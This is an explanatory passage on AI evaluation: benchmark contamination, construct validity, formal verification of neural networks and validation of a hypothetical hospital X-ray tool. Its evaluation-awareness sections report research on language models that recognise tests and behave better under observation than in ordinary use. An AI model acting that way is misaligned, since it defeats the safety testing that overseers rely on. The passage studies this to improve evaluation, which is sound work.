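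Keeping part of a benchmark hidden allows the same comparison. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of the solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the rest. Having access doesn't mean OpenAI trained on them. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems in Tiers 1–3 whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42% of the other 53. The difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the data are compatible both with no contamination and with an advantage of nearly 25 points.

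On the harder Tier 4 problems, the same model solved 25% of the 28 that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it couldn't. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved 18% and 50%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* correctly describes that result as no evidence of overfitting, but it doesn't rule out overfitting either. Seeing a solution is unlikely to make a model worse, so the hidden problems were probably easier for these models, which could conceal any advantage from OpenAI's access to the others. Both models' scores also come from the version of the test that still contained the errors.

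### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

A test with correct answers and unseen questions can still measure the wrong thing. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that gave it a shortcut. The rules allowed it to search the web, so its score was legitimate, but the answer is weaker evidence of mathematical invention than it seems.

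Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have long argued over what an IQ test measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* and write the argument from a score to a conclusion as

M(*F*) ∧ A → I

Here M(*F*) is the measured performance of a set of models *F*, I is the conclusion someone wants to draw, and A is the set of assumptions needed for that conclusion to follow. They recommend stating the conclusion first, then listing the assumptions, collecting evidence for and against each, and narrowing the conclusion to fit the evidence.

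Broader conclusions from a test result require more assumptions. To conclude that a model will be right about equally often on further cases from the same distribution, we need only the statistical assumptions discussed earlier, such as independent test cases. To conclude that it is good at classifying images, we also need the test to represent that task (content validity) and other reasonable tests of the task to give similar results (external validity). If a government uses a weather benchmark to choose a forecasting model, the scores have to reflect the consequences of acting on the forecasts (consequential validity).

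Interpreting a low score also requires assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict events in young people's lives, and every model did poorly. Some wondered whether life outcomes are unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that this would follow only if researchers had ruled out other explanations, such as too few families in the data or important facts that nobody recorded.

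Philosophical accounts of validity differ. On one account, a test is valid if the ability itself causes the scores, so validity is a property of the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka instead treat validity as a property of how the scores are interpreted. On this second account, the same ImageNet photographs can be valid for ranking network designs but not for showing that a computer can see. For the hospital, a 95% score supports the claim that the tool agrees with the hospital's labels. It supports the claim that the tool detects pneumonia only if those labels identify people who have pneumonia.

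Benchmark designers often leave these steps out. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half were meant to measure abstract or contested ideas, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear definition. Only 16% included statistical tests for comparing models. A model's "reasoning score" may therefore have no agreed meaning, even if every question has a correct answer.

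### The software around the model

Testing a language model requires software to give it the questions, pass on its actions and store the results. Evaluators call this software a harness, and the score depends on both the harness and the model.

Suppose evaluators test a hypothetical model twice on a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. It scores 60% with a standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. It scores 95% with a harness that uses the model developer's own features for managing context, the record of earlier steps available to the model at each new step. The model is the same in both tests, so the extra 35 points come from the software around it.

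Both scores are valid. The lower one is better for comparing the model with other companies' models under equal conditions, and the higher one for estimating what a customer could achieve with the developer's software. It is harder to tell how well the model itself learns unfamiliar rules, because part of the success may be due to the software. A buyer with a different harness can't rely on getting either score.

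A model can get the same score in two test set-ups while solving different problems in each. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems through its public web app and six through Epoch AI's own software, but only four were the same. Chance may explain the difference as well as the software does. Other evaluators check their software against a known result. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes reproducing OpenAI's reported figures for GPT-5.4 to validate the set-up. The researchers also found and fixed a few faults in the testing framework.

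### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. This hardly matters for an X-ray classifier, but it matters for language models, especially when a test is meant to show how they will behave rather than what they can do. Like a driver who slows down only for speed cameras, a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

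A little algebra shows when a test result fails to carry over. Suppose a model takes a share *d* of test cases for tests, and mistakes a share *f* of real cases for tests. It does something harmful at a rate *s* when it suspects a test, and at a rate *u* when it doesn't. If the cases are otherwise alike, the rate of harm in use exceeds the measured rate by

(*d* − *f*)(*u* − *s*)

With *d* = 80%, *f* = 20%, *s* = 1% and *u* = 5%, harm occurs in 1.8% of test cases but 4.2% of cases in use. If either bracket is zero, the test rate equals the rate in use. The second bracket can also be negative, because a model might behave worse in a test if it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

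In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated this with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

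Part of this ability may come from shortcuts like those in the X-ray data. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in the ratings of real transcripts depended on which model had written them. Every model rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The test transcripts also contained more short questions and answers and fewer coding sessions than the real ones, so a model could do fairly well just by recognising the format. The real transcripts came from public sources, so they may differ from a company's private traffic. The results show what models can do when asked directly, but a model that could spot a test might never consider the question unprompted.

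Evaluators can also count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. The rates vary enormously:

- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, observed Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of runs in some tests, according to Li and colleagues. They also cite Anthropic's own report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training.
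- *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives 10% to 15% for Sonnet 4.5 in a different kind of audit, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models.
- *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.
- Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of the answers that each of six open-weight models gave to questions about honesty, although signals inside all six distinguished tests from ordinary conversations.

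A low rate of models mentioning that they are being tested is only weak reassurance, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very low rates, but treats them as a lower bound for this reason.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Evidence is more mixed on whether models behave better because they recognise a test. Anthropic's researchers weakened internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are associated with fake or suspicious content, then ran alignment tests, which check whether a model acts against its developers' intentions. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, as we'd expect if recognising tests had been keeping it well behaved. But weakening these features may change more than whether the model thinks it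 is being tested, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from awareness.

Bharadwaj summarises a study by the AI Security Institute and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. The study found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often, and that this inflates their measured safety.

Other researchers found a much smaller effect of test awareness. They inserted a sentence about testing into the written reasoning of eight open-weight models, let the models continue, and compared the answers with those that followed an unrelated sentence. The insertion barely changed answers about safety, alignment, morals or politics when it came a third of the way through, but it moved political answers towards neutrality by 11 percentage points when it came at the start. One explanation is that the models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards.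 The experiment can't rule out that awareness affects answers without ever appearing in the text.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise found only a weak link between detecting tests and behaving differently in them, though it examined behaviour in depth in just one model. Recognition probably changes some models' behaviour in some tests, but nobody has shown that it does so in most. An AUROC of 0.89 is therefore a reason to doubt a good safety result, but we can't use it to work out how far to correct that result.

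Doubt about whether models recognise tests already affects decisions. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned tests too often for the results to be reliable. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an OpenAI researcher, Dan Selsam, who fears that evaluators are losing the ability to test models that don't believe anyone is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, is less pessimistic and thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

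### Private, renewed and realistic tests

Keeping a test private is the usual defence against contamination. OpenAI recommends protecting published files with passwords and adding canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that let developers find the files and remove them from training data. But privacy also makes errors harder to find. Anyone could audit the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, but outsiders could see very few of FrontierMath's problems. Most of FrontierMath's errors remained until Epoch AI ran its own review. Privacy also offers no protection against developers who can see the test, and OpenAI could see most of FrontierMath.

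Replacing the questions regularly helps with contamination too, but new questions bring new mistakes, as happened with SWE-Bench Pro. They also go out of date quickly. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Questions written and marked by experts would probably have fewer faults than tasks extracted automatically from old software projects. OpenAI favours this approach but says it takes a lot of resources.

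The obvious remedy for evaluation awareness is a more realistic test. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the original model's last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages, so the source of the conversation still affected how much it resembled real use.

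Adding realistic detail may do little to stop a model from recognising a test if the task itself is odd. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions to reflect on their situation eliminated this awareness, even in capable models. Some tests will remain hard to disguise because evaluators can't give an agent a real chance to do serious damage.

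Realistic tests also take time to build and check, and outside evaluators often don't have that time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model before its release, but got four. According to a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

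## How to verify stated properties by testing and by proof

An accuracy score is relevant only to the line of the hospital's contract that sets the detection and false-alarm rates. The lines about brightness and edge markers describe what must happen when an image changes. To verify requirements like these, evaluators turn each one into a property they can check directly, then test it on many examples or, for some networks, prove that it holds for every input in a stated range.

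### From a requirement to a checkable property

The contract lets the tool change its answer on no more than 1 image in 100 when someone makes the images up to 5% brighter or darker. This looks precise, but testers still have several things to decide. "Brighter" could mean multiplying every pixel value by the same number or adding the same amount to each. The "answer" could be the number that the model returns or the flag that the radiologist sees. The "1 in 100" also has to refer to some population of images. Suppose the hospital and the developer agree on this property for an image *x*:

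flag(*b* · *x*) = flag(*x*) for every *b* from 0.95 to 1.05

The tool meets the requirement if the property holds for at least 99% of the X-rays that the emergency department takes.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft specification from two international standards bodies, gives a general form for such properties:

{precondition on *x*} *y* = *f*(*x*) {postcondition on *y*}

Whenever the input satisfies the precondition, the output must satisfy the postcondition. In the X-ray example, the precondition is that the input is a brighter or darker copy of a given image, and the postcondition is that the flag matches the original's. A postcondition can also allow the answer to change. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes properties that Collins Aerospace wrote for networks that estimate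 how long an aircraft part will last. Some of them require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie in certain ranges.

If the hospital tests the brightness property on 300 randomly chosen images and the flag never changes, the hospital can be 95% confident that the flag changes on fewer than about 1 in 100 images. With 1,000 images, it can accept up to four changes and reach the same conclusion. But testers can't try every value of *b*. If they try only 0.95 and 1.05, they would miss a flag that disappears at 1.02 and comes back at 1.04.

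They should also choose the changes and the pass marks before they see any results. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), a draft standard on statistical methods, requires developers to specify at the outset which disturbances the system should withstand and to justify the thresholds they set. Evaluators must then test each disturbance separately where they can, and in meaningful combinations, since a real X-ray can be both dark and tilted.

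Requirements can also apply to the data. A short program can completely check the requirement "No patient has images in both the training and the test data" by comparing two lists of patient numbers. "At least 500 training images show adults with pacemakers" is just as easy to check if the archive records pacemakers. Checking becomes much harder when another company owns the data or there is too much to go through, and NIST lists both as obstacles for evaluators.

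Other requirements concern the software around the model:

- A side view never reaches the model.
- If the model returns nothing within a minute, the X-ray keeps its ordinary place in the queue.
- A flag can move an X-ray forward but can never remove one from the queue.

Engineers can trace each of these to the lines of code that implement it. The rule against removing X-rays is especially useful because it ensures that a radiologist gets every image whatever number the model returns, which limits the harm from any mistake the model makes.

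Some requirements can't be made precise enough to verify, as NIST acknowledges. A company that wants a tactful chatbot can count the rude words in the chatbot's replies, but a reply can be tactless without containing any.

### Testing without an answer key

Testers often don't know the right output, so they can't tell whether a test has passed. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem, and ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (2020) treats it as the main challenge in testing AI systems. For X-rays, the oracle is a panel of radiologists, which is slow and expensive.

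Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking a known relation between outputs instead of checking each output individually. Engineers have used it on ordinary software since the 1990s. For example, a program that calculates sines should return the same value for *x* and for π − *x*, and a tester can check this without knowing either value.

For the X-ray tool, testers could take 10,000 unlabelled images, tilt each one by two degrees and count how often the flag changes. They could also use a relation that limits the direction in which the score may change. For example, if they take an image of clear lungs and add a shadow that radiologists accept as typical of pneumonia, the model's score should not fall.

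Testers can check a different kind of relation in a language model that answers questions about medicines. If a drug has a fixed dose per kilogram of body weight, the dose for a 20 kg child should be double the dose for a 10 kg child, as long as it stays below the drug's maximum. A tester can ask about each child in a separate conversation and compare the answers. Answers of 150 mg and 250 mg can't both be right, and the tester can see that without knowing the correct dose. But answers of 150 mg and 300 mg would pass even if the correct doses were 100 mg and 200 mg.

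Two methods from 2020 made such tests familiar to people who work on language models. One of them, CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, starts from a list of abilities a model should have, such as handling negation. For each ability, testers write simple cases with obvious answers, edits that should not change the answer, and edits that should change it in a known direction. For example, adding "The food was cold" to a restaurant review should not raise the predicted rating.

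Contrast sets, by Gardner and colleagues, mostly check for the opposite fault, an answer that stays the same when it should change. People who know a dataset well make small edits to its test cases, usually so that the right answer changes, and then see whether the model's answer changes too. This takes more work than a metamorphic test because the edited cases need new reference answers. It is still necessary, because a tool that never flags anything passes every test in which the answer should stay the same. For the X-ray tool, a contrast set might pair images of the same patients before and after they recovered from pneumonia.

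A metamorphic test is one way to run the contrastive kind of stress test described earlier, and it can reveal many faults in models that score well. Faghih and colleagues ran a metamorphic test of language models in their 2026 rewording experiment, in which GPT-4.1's results conflicted on 15% of school mathematics problems.

The test is only as good as the relation it checks. Pneumonia can occur in either lung, but requiring the same answer for a mirrored X-ray is a poor test because mirroring puts the heart on the wrong side, which happens in about 1 person in 10,000. If the tool changes its answer, it may be reacting to anatomy that was missing from its training data, and the hospital has learned little about its ordinary patients.

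### Every input within a stated distance

Even a good metamorphic test only samples the possible changes, and an attacker needs only one that alters the system's answer. If each pixel in a 224 by 224 image can get one step brighter, get one step darker or stay the same, the number of possible versions has almost 24,000 digits.

A model *f* is locally robust at an input *x*₀ if its answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance ε:

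*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₀) for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a measure of distance. A common choice is the largest change in any single pixel, so ε = 1/255 allows every pixel of an ordinary digital image to change by one step. Local robustness, like other kinds of consistency, doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

### A proof that fails and one that works

A trained network is a fixed formula, so in principle we can prove things about it. Take a network with two inputs, two intermediate values and one output. Like many real networks it uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

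*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(0.5 − *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 0.4

The network raises a flag when *y* is above zero. Suppose *x*₁ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and *x*₂ anything from 0.1 to 0.3, and we want to prove that the network always raises the flag.

The cheapest method is interval propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest possible value at each step. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is smallest at 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and largest at 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so *h*₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. By the same reasoning, *h*₂ lies between 0 and 0.4. Adding the two lowest values gives

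*y* ≥ 0.1 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.3

This proves nothing, because −0.3 is below zero. It doesn't show that the flag can disappear either.

The bound is too low because the method forgets that *h*₁ and *h*₂ depend on the same inputs. *h*₁ is 0.1 only when *x*₁ − *x*₂ is 0.1, and then *h*₂ is 0.4. The two can't be at their lowest together. If we keep the formulas instead of the intervals, we can use the fact that neither ReLU ever receives a negative number here, so both simply pass their input on:

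*y* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + (0.5 − *x*₁ + *x*₂) − 0.4 = 0.1

The output is 0.1 for every allowed input, so the network always raises the flag.

Interval propagation is sound, meaning that if it reports that a property holds, the property does. But it isn't complete, because it can fail to prove a true property. ISO/IEC's draft describes a trade-off between a method's precision and the size of network it can handle.

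### How complete verifiers split cases

The exact calculation was easy because both ReLUs stayed in one mode. If we let *x*₁ range from 0.2 to 0.8, the difference *d* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.7 and each ReLU can be either on (passing its input through) or off (returning zero). Interval propagation now gives *y* ≥ −0.4. A complete verifier can split the problem into cases and use an exact formula in each:

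| Case | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* below 0 | 0 | 0.5 − *d* | 0.1 − *d*, so above 0.1 |
| *d* from 0 to 0.5 | *d* | 0.5 − *d* | 0.1 |
| *d* above 0.5 | *d* | 0 | *d* − 0.4, so above 0.1 |

Two ReLUs with two modes each could give four cases, but they can't both be off, because *d* would have to be below 0 and above 0.5. The output is at least 0.1 in every remaining case, which completes the proof.

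Solvers usually search for a violation of the property. They combine the precondition, the network's formulas and the negation of the postcondition, then check whether any input satisfies all three. Any such input is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network. If no such input exists, the property holds.

The number of cases makes proof difficult. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, a number with 91 digits. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network, and most researchers believe none exists.

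Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, made a complete search practical for some networks of that size. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex starts with values that may violate some ReLU formulas and repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two modes only when repeated repairs fail, so it often avoids checking most of the cases.

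Current tools mostly use branch and bound. They first quickly calculate bounds for the whole region, using straight lines instead of intervals to preserve some of the links between values. If the bounds prove the property, the tool stops. Otherwise it splits one ReLU, or divides the range of an input, and calculates tighter bounds for each part. It discards a part as soon as the bounds rule out a violation there. Graphics processors can work on many parts at the same time.

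### What current verifiers can prove

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest one, held in Lisbon. In the 2025 competition, seven tools attempted up to 25 sets of problems. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong result. The time limits for each set added up to no more than six hours.

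The winner was α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois. These are some of its results, with the number of properties in each set:

| Networks | Parameters | Properties | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
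| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Classifiers for CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| VGG-16, for ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The aircraft networks give a rough idea of the progress since Reluplex, which was tested on the same networks and the same ten kinds of property. Its runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, though on newer hardware.

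The number of parameters doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN left 75 of 200 problems undecided on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, even though their designers had made them shallow and narrow to make verification easier. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, multiply values together, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger, but some of its 18 properties allowed a change to only one pixel.

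The results for traffic signs show that accurate networks can still be far from robust. The three networks classified 82% to 96% of ordinary test images of German signs correctly, yet for 43 of 45 properties, the verifier found a small change that altered the answer. With only three images for each network and five sizes of change for each image, the sample is too small to estimate reliably how often small changes alter these networks' answers.

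The sentence classifiers failed 60% of their properties. These classifiers sort sentences into two classes, such as questions that ask a chatbot whether it is a robot and questions that don't. The designers produced variants of each sentence with the same meaning and turned them into lists of 30 numbers. They then required the classifier to give the same answer everywhere in the smallest box that contained all the variants. This requirement extends a metamorphic relation to infinitely many points. But most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence that someone would write, so a counterexample may never occur in practice.

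The organisers and contributors chose the problems to challenge the tools, so the proportions in the table are not typical failure rates. For the CIFAR-100 networks, for example, the contributors removed images for which a simple method could already prove the property.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. One set in the competition consisted of 50 false properties with counterexamples designed to be hard to find, so any reported proof had to be wrong. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the set, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs of 12 of the false properties, and a tool called CORA reported proofs of 18.

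Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that, because of rounding, broke a property on one type of hardware but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth. NeuralSAT and CORA received points for their claims about the 50 false properties when there was no tolerance, but lost points for the same claims when there was. The organisers say they will explore using known answers to settle such cases.

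A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not apply to the network as it runs on the hospital's computers. ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods therefore recommends rechecking robustness after a change in numerical precision or hardware.

The competition also showed why a failed search for counterexamples is not a proof. SobolBox, a tool that looks for violations by sampling inputs and refining the most promising ones, reported that 816 of the properties for sentence classifiers held. With the small tolerance, 403 of these reports were wrong. SobolBox's developer describes such reports as high-confidence but unsound.

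If verifiers had to produce proofs that a separate program could check, users would have less need to trust the verifiers. The checker could be much simpler than the verifier, because checking a proof is easier than finding one. Kaulen and colleagues call requiring such proofs a longer-term goal for the competition.

### A guarantee that comes from sampling

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's formulas at all. It builds a new classifier *g* from the original *f* by adding random noise to the input many times and taking the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if *f* gives this answer on noisy copies with a probability of at least *p*, and *p* is above one-half, then *g* gives the same answer everywhere within a distance of

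R = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value below which a fraction *p* of a standard normal distribution lies. Distance now means the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixels.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so evaluators estimate it. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the tool flags all 3,000 noisy copies of an X-ray. By the earlier calculation for clean records, we can be 95% confident that *p* is at least 0.999. Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.09, so the radius is about 0.77.

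The guarantee is mathematical once *p* is known, but *p* is estimated from a sample, so there is up to a 5% chance that the claimed radius is too large. The evaluator can make that chance as small as they like by using more copies. An interval proof doesn't have this sampling error, provided the verifier is correct, but smoothing works on a network of any size because evaluators only have to run it. With smoothing, the hospital would have to use *g* instead of *f* and run the network thousands of times for each X-ray, and the network has to remain accurate on noisy images.

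The radius also covers only small changes in brightness. If every pixel of a 224 by 224 image changes by the same amount, a distance of 0.77 allows a change of 0.3% of the full range. Making a mid-grey image 5% brighter moves it a distance of about 5.6, more than seven times as far, so the certificate doesn't verify the contract's brightness requirement. A verifier might do better by treating the brightness factor *b* as the network's only input, since it then has to cover a single number from 0.95 to 1.05 instead of 50,176 separate pixels.

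### Whether proof escapes the dataset

A proof avoids some weaknesses of datasets because it covers every input within a specified region. Within that region, the result doesn't depend on which examples the testers chose, whether the model has memorised them, or whether it can recognise a test.

Choosing the region is hard because nobody has a formula that picks out all possible chest X-rays. Verifiers therefore usually start from images in a dataset and prove robustness close to each one. If the developer proves the brightness property for 990 of 1,000 archive images, the 99% is an average over that dataset. It has a standard error like any other score, and it gives no guarantee for an X-ray from another hospital.

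The regions are also often very small. In one set of competition problems, about robots that recognise objects indoors while the camera moves, the allowed movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. When a solver can neither prove nor disprove a property, ISO/IEC's draft suggests strengthening the precondition, the postcondition or both. A stronger precondition covers fewer inputs, so the developer may have a proof for brightness changes of only 1% when the contract specifies 5%.

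A proof also covers only the property that was stated, which may not be the one that matters. The rule that flags every X-ray with a bedside marker could easily be proved robust, because slight changes to pixels don't erase a marker. The proof would be correct, but the tool would still fail at the second hospital. The hospital needs the tool to flag people who have pneumonia, and there is no formula for that property.

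Some properties can be verified without a dataset. The aircraft networks have only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write preconditions that cover whole ranges of situations. Another set of competition problems requires controllers to satisfy safety properties across the entire range of states, which have two to six dimensions. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems. But these proofs depend on a description of how the controlled system moves. In a related set of problems about a small drone, that description is a neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so the proof applies to the real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

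Developers can also build a property into the X-ray tool that holds for every possible image. Suppose the software replaces the outer edge of each image with black before the model receives it. No change to that edge can then affect the answer, and a reviewer can verify this by reading a few lines of ordinary code. This meets the contract's third requirement as long as all the letters and markers lie within the blackened edge. The model could still recognise the hospital from the rest of the X-ray, though.

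### Draft international standards

The draft with the general form for properties is a version of ISO/IEC 42119-3, which covers "verification and validation analysis" of AI systems, meaning formal methods (mathematical modelling and proof), simulation and evaluation. Simulation is mainly for systems such as self-driving cars, which would be unsafe to test in dangerous situations on real roads. Evaluation includes benchmarking and measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In the draft, these methods complement testing, which ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* covers. The draft doesn't prescribe a single approach for all AI systems.

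Voting on the first final draft of the specification closed in September 2025, and the draft went back to the committee the next month. The second draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026), reached the formal approval stage on 6 February 2026. ANSI, the US standards body, lists this draft as the most recent version in its catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A contract that cites 42119-3 should therefore specify the version.

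A separate series, ISO/IEC 24029, deals only with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is a technical report on how to assess robustness, and Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods to do so. The latest available version of Part 3, on statistical methods, is a draft with a closing date of 27 March 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3*, 2026). Formal and statistical methods complement each other because proof can cover a small region completely and sampling can explore a much wider one.

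### Large models and the parts that can be verified

VGG-16, the largest network in the 2025 competition, has 138 million parameters, while large language models often have hundreds of billions. These results fit NIST's judgement that formal verification of large models is not generally achievable. Some researchers try to build proofs from an understanding of how a model works inside, but so far only for much smaller models. Even with faster verifiers, someone would still have to define "gives sound medical advice" as a formal property.

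A common reply is that engineers can verify a smaller component that limits what the model can do, instead of verifying the whole model. One proposal for the sentence classifiers is to use verified networks as filters that screen messages before they reach a larger system. This would give a real but narrow guarantee about the filter, because the proof doesn't cover the separate, much larger language model that turns each sentence into numbers.

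Ordinary code can give a stronger guarantee. Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds only through a program that rejects any amount above $100. If the program is correct, no single refund will exceed $100, whatever text the model produces. The shop may also need to limit the number of refunds, because the agent could otherwise issue a thousand of $99 each. Neither limit ensures that refunds go to the right customers.

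Engineers can also verify a model's outputs instead of the model. If a language model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step and reject the proof if any step is faulty, however often the model makes mistakes. A program can also check code that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. This avoids the problem of size, since the checker doesn't have to analyse the model's billions of parameters.

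The specification can still be wrong. Someone might ask a model for a program that sorts a list of patients by age, with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list is in order. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same patients as the input. A mathematician faces a similar risk if the formal statement the checker accepted differs slightly from the theorem she had in mind.

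People can write a complete specification for sorting in a couple of lines, but not for most language model outputs, such as summaries and advice, or for the X-ray tool's flags. A checker can confirm that a flag is either "yes" or "no", but it can't determine whether the patient has pneumonia.

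## How to validate a system for its intended use

To find out whether the X-ray tool gets people with pneumonia treated sooner, the hospital has to study the tool together with the staff and patients it affects, because nobody can prove this from a formula. It makes sense to start with a description of the intended use and finish with rules for retesting, because each step determines what the next one has to measure.

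### Describing the use

The hospital's statement of intended use covers the emergency department, the adult patients, the reading queue and the radiologist who reads every image. The testers also need the operating conditions, meaning the circumstances in which the tool is supposed to work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outside assessor should record, and the list works just as well for a hospital's own tests. It includes the system's version and components, its permitted and excluded uses, the people who operate it or are affected by it, the data and other software that influence the results, and anything the assessors left out.

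For the X-ray tool, the record might specify version 2.1 with a threshold of 0.5, and front views from the department's three machines. The people affected include everyone else in the queue, since moving one patient forward delays others. The record might exclude reading children's X-rays and treating a missing flag as an all-clear.

The second exclusion is hard to enforce. When no radiologist is on duty at night, a tired doctor might well send a patient home because the tool raised no flag. If the hospital expects this, it should either test that use as well or keep the flags off the doctor's screen.

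### Choosing which conditions to test

Next, the testers list the conditions that vary in the department and could affect the result. There might be ten: the patient's age, body size, position, other lung diseases and implanted devices, the machine, the exposure, the technician's experience, the time of day and the length of the queue. If each has four values (four age bands, for example), there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A hospital that takes 50,000 X-rays a year would need 21 years to produce that many images, even if no combination repeated.

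Pairwise testing requires only that any two values from different conditions appear together in at least one test. Ten conditions with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so the tests must cover 720 combinations. A single test covers 45 of them, and 28 well-chosen tests cover them all. The method comes from testing ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found in 2004 that most of the software failures they examined depended on one condition or on two together, and none depended on more than six.

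That pattern may not hold for a neural network, which combines thousands of pixel values at once. One image per combination also shows little about a system that is right 95% of the time. Testing 50 images for each of the 28 combinations would require 1,400, and the archive may not contain 50 elderly patients with pacemakers who were lying down for an X-ray on the oldest machine.

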